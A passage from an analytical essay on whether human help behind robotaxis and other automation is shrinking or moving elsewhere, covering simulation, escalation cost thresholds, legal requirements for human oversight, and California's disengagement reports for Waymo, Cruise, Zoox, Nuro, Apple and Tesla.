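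This partly answers the objection. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would have sensed, so it can reproduce useful events that no Waymo car has encountered and no Waymo engineer has imagined. But someone still has to choose the footage or write the description, and people cannot request a strange combination of circumstances that they have not thought of.

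Novikov's analysis of training data helps show how simulation can prepare a system for rare situations. Suppose four kinds of situation make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of what a system will meet. With only five training examples, the best plan includes none of the rarest kind. With ten, it gives that kind about 14% of the examples, nearly three times its natural share. As the number of examples grows, the best plan approaches an equal share for all four. A developer with a good simulator can generate enough examples to get close to equal shares, so rarity on the road matters much less. But the calculation requires a list of the kinds of situation, which a developer facing a heavy tail does not have.

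Simulation should reduce m more than ν. After one car encounters a flooded street, engineers can simulate thousands of variations instead of waiting for the next flood, but someone still has to encounter or imagine the first one.

A self-driving car can still mishandle a hazard that its engineers anticipated. About ten weeks after Waymo showed its simulated flood, one of its empty robotaxis drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow down but still drive into standing water, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator. The incident suggests that forecasters should not treat a situation as solved once a company can simulate it. It was not a fair test of the simulator, however, because the February demonstration does not prove that Waymo had used such scenes to train the software on the road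 in April.

### Stopping instead of asking

Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while its engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). A company can always reduce interventions by narrowing the operating domain like this, but the service is then unavailable in some weather or on some streets, and passengers may need a human driver instead.

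Once a trip has started, a car that is uncertain how to proceed can pull over and wait without requesting help. Sometimes this is enough, because a lorry finishes unloading or the car finds another route. In such cases, a car that waits needs less help than one that requests it at once, and the reduction could be large if short blockages cause many of the requests.

But a road may stay closed for hours, and the car cannot wait there indefinitely with a passenger inside. Koopman argues in the 2025 essay that even an acceptably safe robotaxi will sometimes get stranded and need a person to free it. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he describes a safe stop as a holding pattern until a human can sort things out. Stopping can therefore replace a brief question with a longer job for someone at the scene. When a grass fire closed a road in the San Francisco Bay Area, a Waymo car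 carrying a passenger could not handle the situation, and a police officer had to get in and move it.

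## The view that the human work moves elsewhere or is kept on purpose

The police officer who moved the Waymo car away from the grass fire did work a taxi driver would normally do, and Waymo's staffing records would not include it. Some researchers think automation usually shifts work like this, taking over one task and leaving other tasks to people, often different people in less visible jobs.

A separate argument is that companies and governments will keep people involved even where a machine could manage alone, because human help may cost less than mistakes or the law may require it.

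### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of leftover work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

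People are poorly suited to both jobs. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice and someone who has only been watching has little feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the emergency probably requires more skill than usual.

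Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely practise on the job. Suppose an operator intervenes 100 times a year for ten minutes each time, about 17 hours in all, which keeps her skills fresh. Engineers then improve the system until she intervenes only twice a year, but she now needs 40 hours a year on a simulator to stay competent. Interventions have fallen by 98%, but the total time she spends intervening and training has more than doubled.

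The argument is weaker where a machine can safely stop and wait. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown for any process that is simple and cheap to shut down. A remote assistant has time to look around if the robotaxi can pull over, whereas a safety driver may have a second or two. A Bangor University article on London's safety drivers considers whether theirs is a new skilled occupation or a temporary job that will last only until the cars can work alone. For now, these drivers can rely on skills they learned in ordinary cars. Bainbridge saw the same in the plants of her day, where former manual operators monitored the machines, and she doubted that later generations would have their skills.

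### Mindell's case against full autonomy

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, argues more broadly in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that automation changes what people do without eliminating their involvement. In a review of the book, Hathaway quotes three beliefs that Mindell considers myths: that technology progresses from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy, that machines replace human jobs one for one, and that robots can operate entirely on their own.

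His evidence comes mostly from extreme environments, as he explained in MIT News' *Robots and us*. Engineers expected for decades that fully automated submersibles would take over deep-sea exploration, but as underwater communications improved, keeping a person in contact with the vehicle became more useful. Apollo's planners expected the astronauts to be little more than passengers, yet the astronauts handled the moon landings with a computer's help. Airliners have automated much of the flying, but pilots still manage the systems and catch mistakes.

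Part of Mindell's claim is true almost by definition, because it is hard to imagine a useful machine that nobody directs at all. Hathaway's review includes the line "Only a rock is truly autonomous". But a passenger who tells a taxi where to go is not correcting it, so the intervention rate could fall to zero even if people always chose the destinations.

Mindell also told MIT News in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful model. By March 2026, passengers could take paid rides without a safety driver in more than 20 cities (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). His prediction looks wrong for taxis, but a robotaxi with remote staff fits fairly well with his observation that advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network".

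His examples may have misled him because they come from fields where removing the person saves relatively little. Two pilots on a flight with 180 passengers add little to the price of each ticket. A taxi driver carries one or two passengers at a time, and Salvador reports that the driver can account for more than half of a conventional taxi's total cost, so a taxi company has much more reason than an airline to keep trying to automate the job.

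### The last mile of automation

Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, describe people whose work customers never see. In one example, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and Uber's software flags his account because the selfie he takes to prove his identity no longer matches the photo on file. A worker in Hyderabad, whom Uber reaches through another company's platform, compares the two photos before a timer runs out and approves him. The passenger and driver never learn that she was involved. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, depended on a check like this.

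Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, spent five years studying people in the United States and India whom companies hire to do what software cannot. They call the gap between what a person and a computer can do the "last mile" of automation. The workers' answers help to train the software, and the workers then move on to whatever it cannot do next. Because people keep thinking of new uses for AI, Gray and Suri doubt that anyone can be sure the last mile will ever end. They call this the "paradox of automation's last mile".

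Content moderation is a good example of a human task that hardly existed before automation helped create it. Once social media became popular, companies needed to remove far more offensive material than their software could reliably identify, so they hired people to judge the rest. The software has improved since, partly because of those people's work.

This argument can hold even if the intervention rate for a given product falls to zero. If software learns to match every selfie, the worker in Hyderabad will have no more selfies to check, though she may find work labelling medical images. The total amount of such work across the economy may still grow. Gray and Suri are mostly making a claim about that total, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict the rate for one product.

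Their figures also show how little time hidden help can take. If 13,000 checks a day are 1% of pickups, Uber had about 1.3 million pickups a day. If each check took a minute, the checkers would have spent about 217 hours a day on the task, or 27 eight-hour shifts, which is only 0.6 seconds per pickup. That work should be counted, but almost all the human time in each ride would still be the driver's.

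### Who does a taxi driver's work

In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) listed who carried out each task in a taxi service. They took 11 robotaxi rides, interviewed 13 experts and drew on two detailed studies of taxi and Uber drivers. The table is a simplified version of their findings.

| Task | Traditional taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
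| Collecting the fare | Driver | App |
| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with a crash | Driver | Field support agent |
| Helping riders inside the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Monitoring the car remotely | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

A driver's job consists of several tasks, and the machine has taken over the largest. New employees do some of the rest. The technology has also created other tasks. For example, technicians start up the software and download the data the cars collect, and mechanics maintain the sensors.

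Other work seems to have disappeared without anyone taking it over. A taxi driver might help a disabled passenger into the car or settle an argument between riders. Robotaxi companies have tried to replace some of this help with automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but one of the experts said little technology could substitute for "people helping people". If a passenger brings a friend to help, the friend does the work and no company will record it.

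The same three researchers published a fuller study in the journal *Systems Engineering* in 2026. According to Salvador, they found that companies split some tasks among several roles, combined others into a new or larger job, and added roles to support the automated system. The study describes how work changes but does not estimate how many people the industry will need.

News reports fit this view. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reports that former drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft now clean and service Waymo's cars. Burleigh (2026) reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, says the company will still need human technicians and operators. She has a reason to reassure the public about jobs, but the former Lyft drivers are evidence that at least some of those jobs exist.

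### When help is worth its price

Bainbridge expected people to stay involved partly because automating some work would cost more than it was worth. A similar calculation applies each time a machine has to decide whether to ask for help. The machine should ask when

pL > c

Here p is the chance that the machine errs if it acts alone, L is the cost of a mistake, and c is the cost of asking a person. If asking costs $1 and a mistake costs $500, the machine should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1 ÷ 500, or 0.2%. If asking costs $0.25, the threshold falls to 0.05%.

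The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on classification, published in 1957 and 1970. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves the same rule for AI agents deciding whether to act or hand a task to a person. When estimates of p are accurate, any other threshold gives a higher average loss.

Cheaper help can therefore increase the intervention rate. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions of three kinds, and a person always gives the right answer when asked.

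| Kind of decision | Number | Chance of error | Ask if help costs $1? | Ask if help costs $0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 0.01% | No | No |
| Doubtful | 800 | 0.1% | No | Yes |
| Hard | 200 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

The machine sends 200 requests for help when each costs $1, and 1,000 when each costs $0.25. The company's spending on help rises from $200 to $250, but the extra requests prevent mistakes that would cost a total of $400 on average. The company is better off, and the intervention rate has risen fivefold even though the machine is as good as before.

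Suppose engineers cut the chance of error on every decision tenfold. If help still costs $1, the machine no longer needs to request it, because even the hard decisions carry only a 0.1% chance of error. But if the price has fallen to $0.25, the machine should still request help with the 200 hard decisions. An observer who saw 200 requests both before and after the change might think that nothing had improved.

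The rule therefore doesn't guarantee people a permanent role. Requests stop once every chance of error is below c/L. They can continue as the machine improves only if help gets cheaper or mistakes get more expensive. Help might well get cheaper, since a better interface could let a remote worker answer in five seconds instead of thirty. But a person's time always costs something, so c cannot fall to zero.

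The losses from a mistake can far exceed the immediate damage. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. According to the California State Assembly, the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. A company that could lose its whole business over one incident has reason to set L very high. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so a system should request human help more often when the stakes rise.

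The people who answer can also be wrong, as the remote assistant in Austin was about the school bus. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes their errors in the price of asking. If a person has a chance q of making an equally costly mistake, acting alone costs pL on average and asking costs c + qL. The machine should then ask only when

(p − q)L > c

If help costs $1, a mistake costs $500 and the person is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. The machine in the table should then no longer ask for help, even with its hard decisions. Once a machine is less likely than a person to be wrong about a case, asking is not worth it even if help is free. Anyone who expects cheap help to keep people involved indefinitely would therefore need to show that people remain better than the machine at some cases, or that the company gains something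 else from asking, such as someone to hold responsible.

The rule also depends on the machine's estimate of its own chance of error. If the machine estimates a 0.1% chance when the real chance is 1%, it will act alone, which saves $1 on help but costs an average of $5 in mistakes. Its low intervention rate would look like progress. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that should answer when its confidence is above 80%, so it doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%. But a company that sets its threshold at a 0.2% chance of error needs its machine to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%, which is much harder.

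*Removable Defects* argues that a system needs far less effort to notice that a task is beyond it than to solve the task. A standard result in statistics implies that each tenfold cut in the share of such tasks that the system overlooks requires the same amount of additional evidence. If so, machines could become good at asking for help long before they stop needing it. But the statistical result applies only to independent pieces of evidence, and a car's successive camera images of the same fog are not independent.

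A company may hire a fixed number of reviewers and send them the cases where a check is likely to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that under the best such policy, each additional check saves no more than the one before. The intervention rate then depends on how many reviewers the company hired. A company with 50 reviewers will keep them all busy until it decides that the last few checks are not worth the wages.

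### Rules that require a person

Bainbridge also expected people to stay because she thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Several governments have since required human involvement by law, but their rules have very different effects on the amount of human work.

California requires companies to test first with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At an average of 25 miles per hour, the first phase for light vehicles requires 2,000 hours of safety-driver time, however well the car drives. A company does this only once, so those hours average about 1.2 minutes per 1,000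 miles over the next 100 million miles of service.

Other duties continue for as long as the service runs. Companies in California must respond to calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and their remote drivers and assistants must meet training and qualification standards. State law also calls for a remote human operator to be able to immobilize a car. In practice, somebody has to be on shift overnight even if no car needs help. A company with 5,000 cars can spread that person's wages over many more rides than a company with 50.

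California's new rules also let the DMV respond to safety problems by requiring a test driver or support worker to be in the car under certain conditions. Such an order would immediately and sharply raise the human time per mile, even with no change in the software.

German law, as amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. China's Ministry of Transport went further in trial guidelines issued in December 2023, which allowed driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff but required at least one for every three vehicles. That is at least 20 minutes of staff time for every hour a car is in service, however rarely it needs help. Of all these rules, the Chinese ratio comes closest to setting a true minimum for human time per unit, which would hold until the government changed the ratio.

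Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them if necessary. A company could meet this requirement with an intervention rate of zero. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, even if the software is almost never wrong.

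### How much work is left

One objection to this view is that human work can shrink even as it moves elsewhere. If a company lays off 100 drivers and hires ten remote assistants, some of the work has moved, but most of it is gone. A list of new job titles can't show how much work remains, so we need to measure human time per unit of output.

The best available estimate suggests that a shift to robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, though the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. It comes from *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, in which Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built cost models of robotaxi and conventional taxi services from observation, documents and interviews with 27 experts. Kaplan told George Washington University, in *Rethinking the Road* (2024), that people easily forget the labour hidden behind AI, which is a fair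 point, but her estimate still implies that most of the frontline work would disappear.

These results come from a model and depend on how many cars each worker can support. They cover only frontline jobs, leaving out engineers and the people who label training data, some of whom Gray and Suri would count as ghost workers. Including them would make the reduction smaller, though probably not by much in a very large fleet, since the same software can run every car.

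Much of the remaining human work has little to do with interventions. Suppose an ordinary taxi ride takes 25 minutes of human time, and a robotaxi ride takes one minute of remote help and seven minutes of cleaning, charging, repairs and field support. The robotaxi ride takes eight minutes in total, or 68% less. If the software then improves until nobody needs to help it remotely, the total falls only to seven minutes, because the cars still need to be cleaned, charged and repaired. Some companies hope to automate charging and washing as well, but Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the equipment would have to cost less than paying a person.

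Companies may also lose interest in removing the last few remote workers. In the 2024 model, costs depend heavily on staffing when each worker supports only a few cars, but the savings from scale come fairly quickly. For example, if a remote worker costs $30 an hour, supporting ten cars instead of one cuts the hourly cost per car from $30 to $3. Going from ten cars to 100 saves only another $2.70. The company would do better to keep the extra staff if longer waits for help lost it more than $2.70 an hour per car in fares.

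## What counts of safety-driver takeovers show

A long record of interventions should help show whether human help is disappearing, levelling off or moving elsewhere. The longest public record comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars reported takeovers every year for about a decade. In 2020 Waymo's cars went about 24 times as far between takeovers as they had in the first report, but they fell short of that distance in every later year. The rate appears to have levelled off, but the reports covered a changing and increasingly unusual part of Waymo's driving.

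### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off self-driving mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. If nobody was at the wheel, switching off the technology counted as a disengagement when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

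Every company with a testing permit had to report by 1 January on the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, who or what started it, and an explanation a non-technical reader could follow. The company also listed the miles each car drove in self-driving mode each month.

The definition leaves out most of the times people take the wheel. Waymo (2016) told the state that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, usually for routine reasons such as a smoother ride, but it reported 124 disengagements. This complied with the rule, which the DMV had worded so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement".

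California required companies to report only on testing. Driving under the separate deployment permits it issues for commercial services was exempt, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies also left out simulations, driving on private roads or in other states, and any system below Level 3, such as the driver-assistance system in Tesla owners' cars.

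### Waymo's takeovers from 2015 to 2025

The table starts with Waymo's 2016 filing. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Waymo (2019) and Matthews's *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif* (2019), and those for 2019 and 2020 come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). For 2021, the mileage comes from Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* and the number of takeovers from Hawkins, a transport reporter. The main sources for later years are The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

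| Year to November | Test miles | Reported takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | about 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | about 1.26 million | about 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | over 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | over 2.3 million | 292 | about 8,000 |
| 2022 | – | – | about 17,000 |
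| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2024 | – | – | under 19,234 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The 2024 entry is an upper limit, inferred from Consumer Watchdog's statement that Waymo improved in 2025. The 2023 row counts only miles with a safety driver. Waymo also drove 1.2 million test miles that year with nobody at the wheel, and including them would raise the average to 22,919 miles per takeover.

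Waymo's distance between takeovers rose every year until 2020, then fell by almost three quarters in one year. In 2025 it was still 36% below its peak.

The peak is uncertain because it is based on 21 takeovers in a year when the pandemic kept many test cars off the road. If takeovers happen independently, the true figure for 2020 could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,600 to 48,000 miles per takeover. The equivalent range for 2025 is about 16,600 to 22,400, so the two years may differ less than they appear to. But chance cannot explain the drop in 2021, when Waymo reported 292 takeovers. At the 2020 rate, it would have had about 77 over the same mileage.

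A forecaster in 2020 who extended Waymo's past trend would have predicted another 24-fold gain over the next five years, to about 720,000 miles per takeover by 2025. That is 37 times the figure Waymo reported.

The early drop in takeovers may also overstate how much the driving improved. In 2016 Waymo's reported takeovers fell from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. Takeovers that began when the car's own checks found a fault, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Takeovers that the driver judged necessary for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. About 95% of the drop therefore came from fewer detected faults. Waymo also chose how sensitive the checks were, so it could have lowered the count by making them less sensitive.

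### Cruise, Zoox and Nuro

Cruise's reported rate improved even faster than Waymo's. Its cars drove 1,214 miles per takeover in 2017, according to The Robot Report, and 5,205 in 2018. The figure had risen to 28,520 by 2020, almost level with Waymo's, and to about 41,700 in 2021. Cruise reported only nine takeovers in 2022, about one every 96,000 miles. It reported none for 2023, when its cars covered 583,624 miles with safety drivers.

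Cruise had its best takeover record in 2023, the year its service collapsed. That August its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly, the company agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash, and the state suspended the company's permits that month.

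By then, the safety-driver figures covered only a small part of Cruise's testing. Its cars drove more than 2 million test miles that year with nobody at the wheel, over three times as many as with a safety driver. No safety driver could take over on those trips, and the zero disengagements Cruise reported did not include the stoppages on city streets.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 14 takeovers in 2,244 miles in 2017, or one every 160 miles, according to Claims Journal (2018). It drove about 1,600 miles per takeover in both 2019 and 2020, and 177,602 miles per takeover in 2023. This 109-fold increase in three years could reflect better software, easier test routes, a stricter definition of a takeover, or some combination.

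By 2025 Zoox's average had dropped to 60,682 miles per takeover, but its cars did not necessarily get worse. The 2023 average is based on four takeovers, and the 2025 average on 20 over more miles. With so few takeovers, one cautious safety driver could noticeably change the result.

The developer Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 (103 takeovers in 210,544 miles) but only 646 in 2025 (244 takeovers in 157,561 miles). This change is much too large to be chance. Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, so it may have been testing a different vehicle or harder routes. Consumer Watchdog treats the figures as a sign that the technology isn't ready. The group was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Uber at the time, but its concern about a threefold rise in takeovers per mile is reasonable.

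### Mature driving leaves the record

A company normally seeks a deployment permit for places where its cars already drive well. Once it has the permit, the disengagement reports no longer count its commercial driving there, and a larger share of the remaining test miles is likely to involve new streets, vehicles or software. The average disengagement rate can rise for this reason alone.

Suppose a company tests its cars for a million miles in an easy suburb, with a takeover every 50,000 miles, and for another million downtown, with one every 10,000. It reports 120 takeovers in 2 million miles, or one every 16,667 miles. The next year, the company starts commercial service in the suburb, and miles driven there are no longer included in the data. Downtown, the cars now go 15,000 miles between takeovers, a 50% improvement. The company must report 15,000, so its published average falls by 10%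 even if the cars have also improved in the suburb.

Waymo's commercial driving soon far exceeded its testing. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 82.4 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. The 174 takeovers it reported for 2025 came from 3.3 million test miles. They don't measure how often its ordinary passenger service needed help, because that service has no safety drivers.

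Changes in the state's total test mileage are also hard to interpret. The total fell from 9.07 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* says the drop was probably due to Waymo moving from testing to deployment. That is likely part of the explanation, but Cruise had driven about 2.6 million test miles in 2023 before losing its permits, so its absence could account for more than half of the drop.

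### Harder streets and new vehicles

Waymo's rise in takeovers in 2021 came as it greatly expanded testing in San Francisco. Choi quotes James Jeffs, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, who called the city "a crucible of fire" because of its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo had earlier done most of its California testing in and around suburban Mountain View. Hawkins reports that Waymo attributed the rise to a new vehicle. Both changes could have contributed, and the annual totals don't show how much each did.

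San Francisco's difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Cruise did all its California testing there in 2019, according to Claims Journal. If it was still testing mainly there in 2021, it drove about five times as far between takeovers as Waymo did on similar streets. Cruise may have driven better, chosen quieter routes and hours, or reported fewer of its takeovers. Its later troubles give reason to doubt that better driving was the whole reason.

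Waymo had warned in 2019 that new territory and new skills would bring more disengagements, which it called "actually a good thing" because they reveal problems to fix. This is a fair description of testing, but a company could also use it to excuse any bad year, so outsiders would need separate rates for old and new areas to check it. The law required companies to report the type of road for each takeover and the monthly mileage for each vehicle, but not the mileage for each type of road, which is needed to calculate a rate for freeways or city streets.

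A company could improve its published average by avoiding the hardest places to drive. The law firm Fenwick argues that the reports encouraged companies to test in easier conditions. If so, the companies with the best averages may sometimes have learned the least from their test miles.

### Deciding which takeovers count

The legal definition depends on whether safe operation required the driver to take over. After a takeover, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Waymo therefore replays the event in its simulator, varying the timing and speeds to see whether a small change would have made the outcome worse.

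A simple count gives every takeover equal weight, but Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, points out in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that takeovers differ greatly in importance. Some happen because the safety driver is needlessly cautious. In others, the car would have drifted out of its lane with nobody nearby, or another motorist was at fault. Only some prevented a collision.

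Waymo's figures suggest that most reported takeovers do not prevent a collision. VentureBeat reports that 29 takeovers probably prevented a collision during 6.1 million miles of Waymo's testing in Phoenix, or one every 210,000 miles. In California in 2019, Waymo reported a takeover of any kind every 13,219 miles, about 16 times as often. Phoenix's suburban streets may be easier to drive, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

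But these judgements depend on the company's own simulator, so a company that excludes takeovers because they were harmless in simulation is evaluating itself. Outsiders would need the recordings to check the result, and the annual reports contained only brief descriptions.

Apple's test cars averaged 1.1 miles per takeover in 2018 and 118 in 2019, while the company cut its test mileage substantially. The average was 145 miles in 2020 and about 142 in 2023. Because it rose about a hundredfold in one year and then rose little by 2023, the jump looks more like the result of a new way of counting or testing than of a sudden improvement in software. Apple's explanations from 2018 offer little help in identifying the cause because, as Matthews notes, the company used vague labels such as "manual takeover" and "controls".

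Very small samples produced stranger results. Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles in 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* notes that nearly all of them happened in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. For 2019 Tesla reported no takeovers, but on a single 12-mile trip, which is too short to show much about the car.

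Developers had complained about the reports for years. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called them "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", even though his company ranked near the top. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, warned that judging companies by takeovers could pressure safety drivers. A driver who delays taking over in order to improve the company's published rate makes the test more dangerous.

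The companies also had an interest in discrediting a measure that could embarrass them. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of their objections seemed disingenuous because they could have explained each takeover more fully. Waymo's 2016 filing supports his point. It broke down the company's 124 takeovers by cause, location and month and gave the driver's reaction time for many of them, which helped readers interpret the total.

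### Analysing all the companies together

In the peer-reviewed study *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025) combined the companies' reports, sorted about 39,000 disengagements into six causes, and compared who or what had started them. The data cover 2019 to 2022, plus a few events from late 2018, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Test drivers started 77% of the takeovers, and the cars' systems started the rest. Path-planning problems caused 17% of takeovers, and failures to perceive the surroundings caused about 10%. The largest category, at 39%, was "operator takeover", which doesn't specify what went wrong, so the study cannot show which weakness most often led to takeovers.

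Its annual totals give about 6.4 takeovers per 1,000 miles in 2019, 1.2 in 2021 and 1.6 in 2022. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz together contributed 61% of the takeovers, while Waymo contributed less than 3%, despite driving more than 4 million miles from 2019 to 2021 alone. A change in how much Apple tested could therefore move the combined rate more than any improvement at Waymo, so these rates don't show how a typical self-driving car progressed.

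Apple's influence was just as large in 2023, when it reported 3,194 of the state's 6,570 takeovers while driving about 5% of the test miles. The company-by-company growth models described earlier avoid this problem, but they still depend on what each company chooses to count and where it chooses to test.

### Why California ended the reports

California's new rules of 28 April 2026 abolished disengagement reporting. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that companies had to report every deactivation of self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

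That description is broader than the old rule, which covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. The DMV had chosen that wording to exclude routine events. The reports did mix serious problems with cautious driving, but this happened because companies applied a vague safety test differently. A clearer definition might have fixed part of the problem while keeping the series going.

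The department also says that commenters on the draft rules asked for a narrower measure, partly to spare companies from reporting deactivations unrelated to safety. Consumer Watchdog defended the old reports in 2018, saying they gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Both views are defensible, since a measure can be poor for ranking companies and still reveal problems that the companies would not otherwise disclose.

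Companies must now report several other things:

| New measure | What it covers | Main limit for measuring human help |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | May leave out bad decisions by a system that is otherwise working |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person must retrieve or drive it | Leaves out brief advice from remote staff |
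| Hard braking | Sudden slowing during testing on roads with limits of at least 35 mph | Records the car's behaviour, whether or not anyone helps |
| Miles travelled | Driving under testing and deployment permits | Gives a denominator, not a count of help |

The first measure may catch far fewer takeovers than the old one. Safety drivers started 191 of Waymo's 212 reported takeovers in 2023, and the system started the other 21. If the new rule had counted only takeovers started by the system, Waymo's count would have fallen by 90% with no change in its cars. The real drop would probably be smaller because a driver can also take over in response to a malfunction. Even so, joining the two series into one trend would be misleading.

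Immobilization reports fill a more important gap because they cover commercial services as well as tests. Companies must report how long a car was stuck, what they tried before someone moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. These details would have been useful in 2023, when the DMV learned of such incidents mainly from the news and social media.

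The department said in April that some provisions would take effect over the following months. As of early December 2026, no figures collected under the new rules appear to be public, and the test-driver record ends in November 2025.

### What Tesla owners log

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a Level 2 system, so its millions of miles on public roads never appeared in California's reports. Tesla does not publish its internal takeover data either. Enthusiasts have tried to supply the missing data through the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives and any problems. Drivers record problems through the car's screen and upload them later, and the most active contributors receive weekly recognition (Fortune, 2025).

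On the FSD Community Tracker, a takeover is critical if the driver acted to prevent an unsafe situation, such as a collision or running a red light. A takeover because the car chose the wrong lane is normally non-critical. The distinction is clearer than California's in some ways, but each owner applies it alone, without a simulator to check what would have happened if they hadn't taken over.

In July 2025 the tracker showed a critical takeover about every 340 miles. Roth's June 2026 analysis, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, gives about 1,950 miles between critical takeovers for version 14 of the software and 395 for version 13. If the two groups of drives were similar, this would be nearly a fivefold improvement.

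Owners choose whether to join, when to turn the system on and which drives to upload, so the drives being compared may not have been similar. An owner who has learned to switch the system off before a difficult junction will record fewer takeovers there. Enthusiasts may also forgive mistakes that would alarm other drivers, and angry owners may log mistakes more carefully. It is hard to know which way the results are biased overall, and collecting more miles would not remove the bias.

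Averages that mix road types or software versions can also mislead. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the tracker's city-only average had risen from 21 to just 40 miles per critical takeover. Tesla had also replaced the highway software partway through the version used as the baseline. When the baseline was restricted to the newer software, the highway improvement looked much more gradual.

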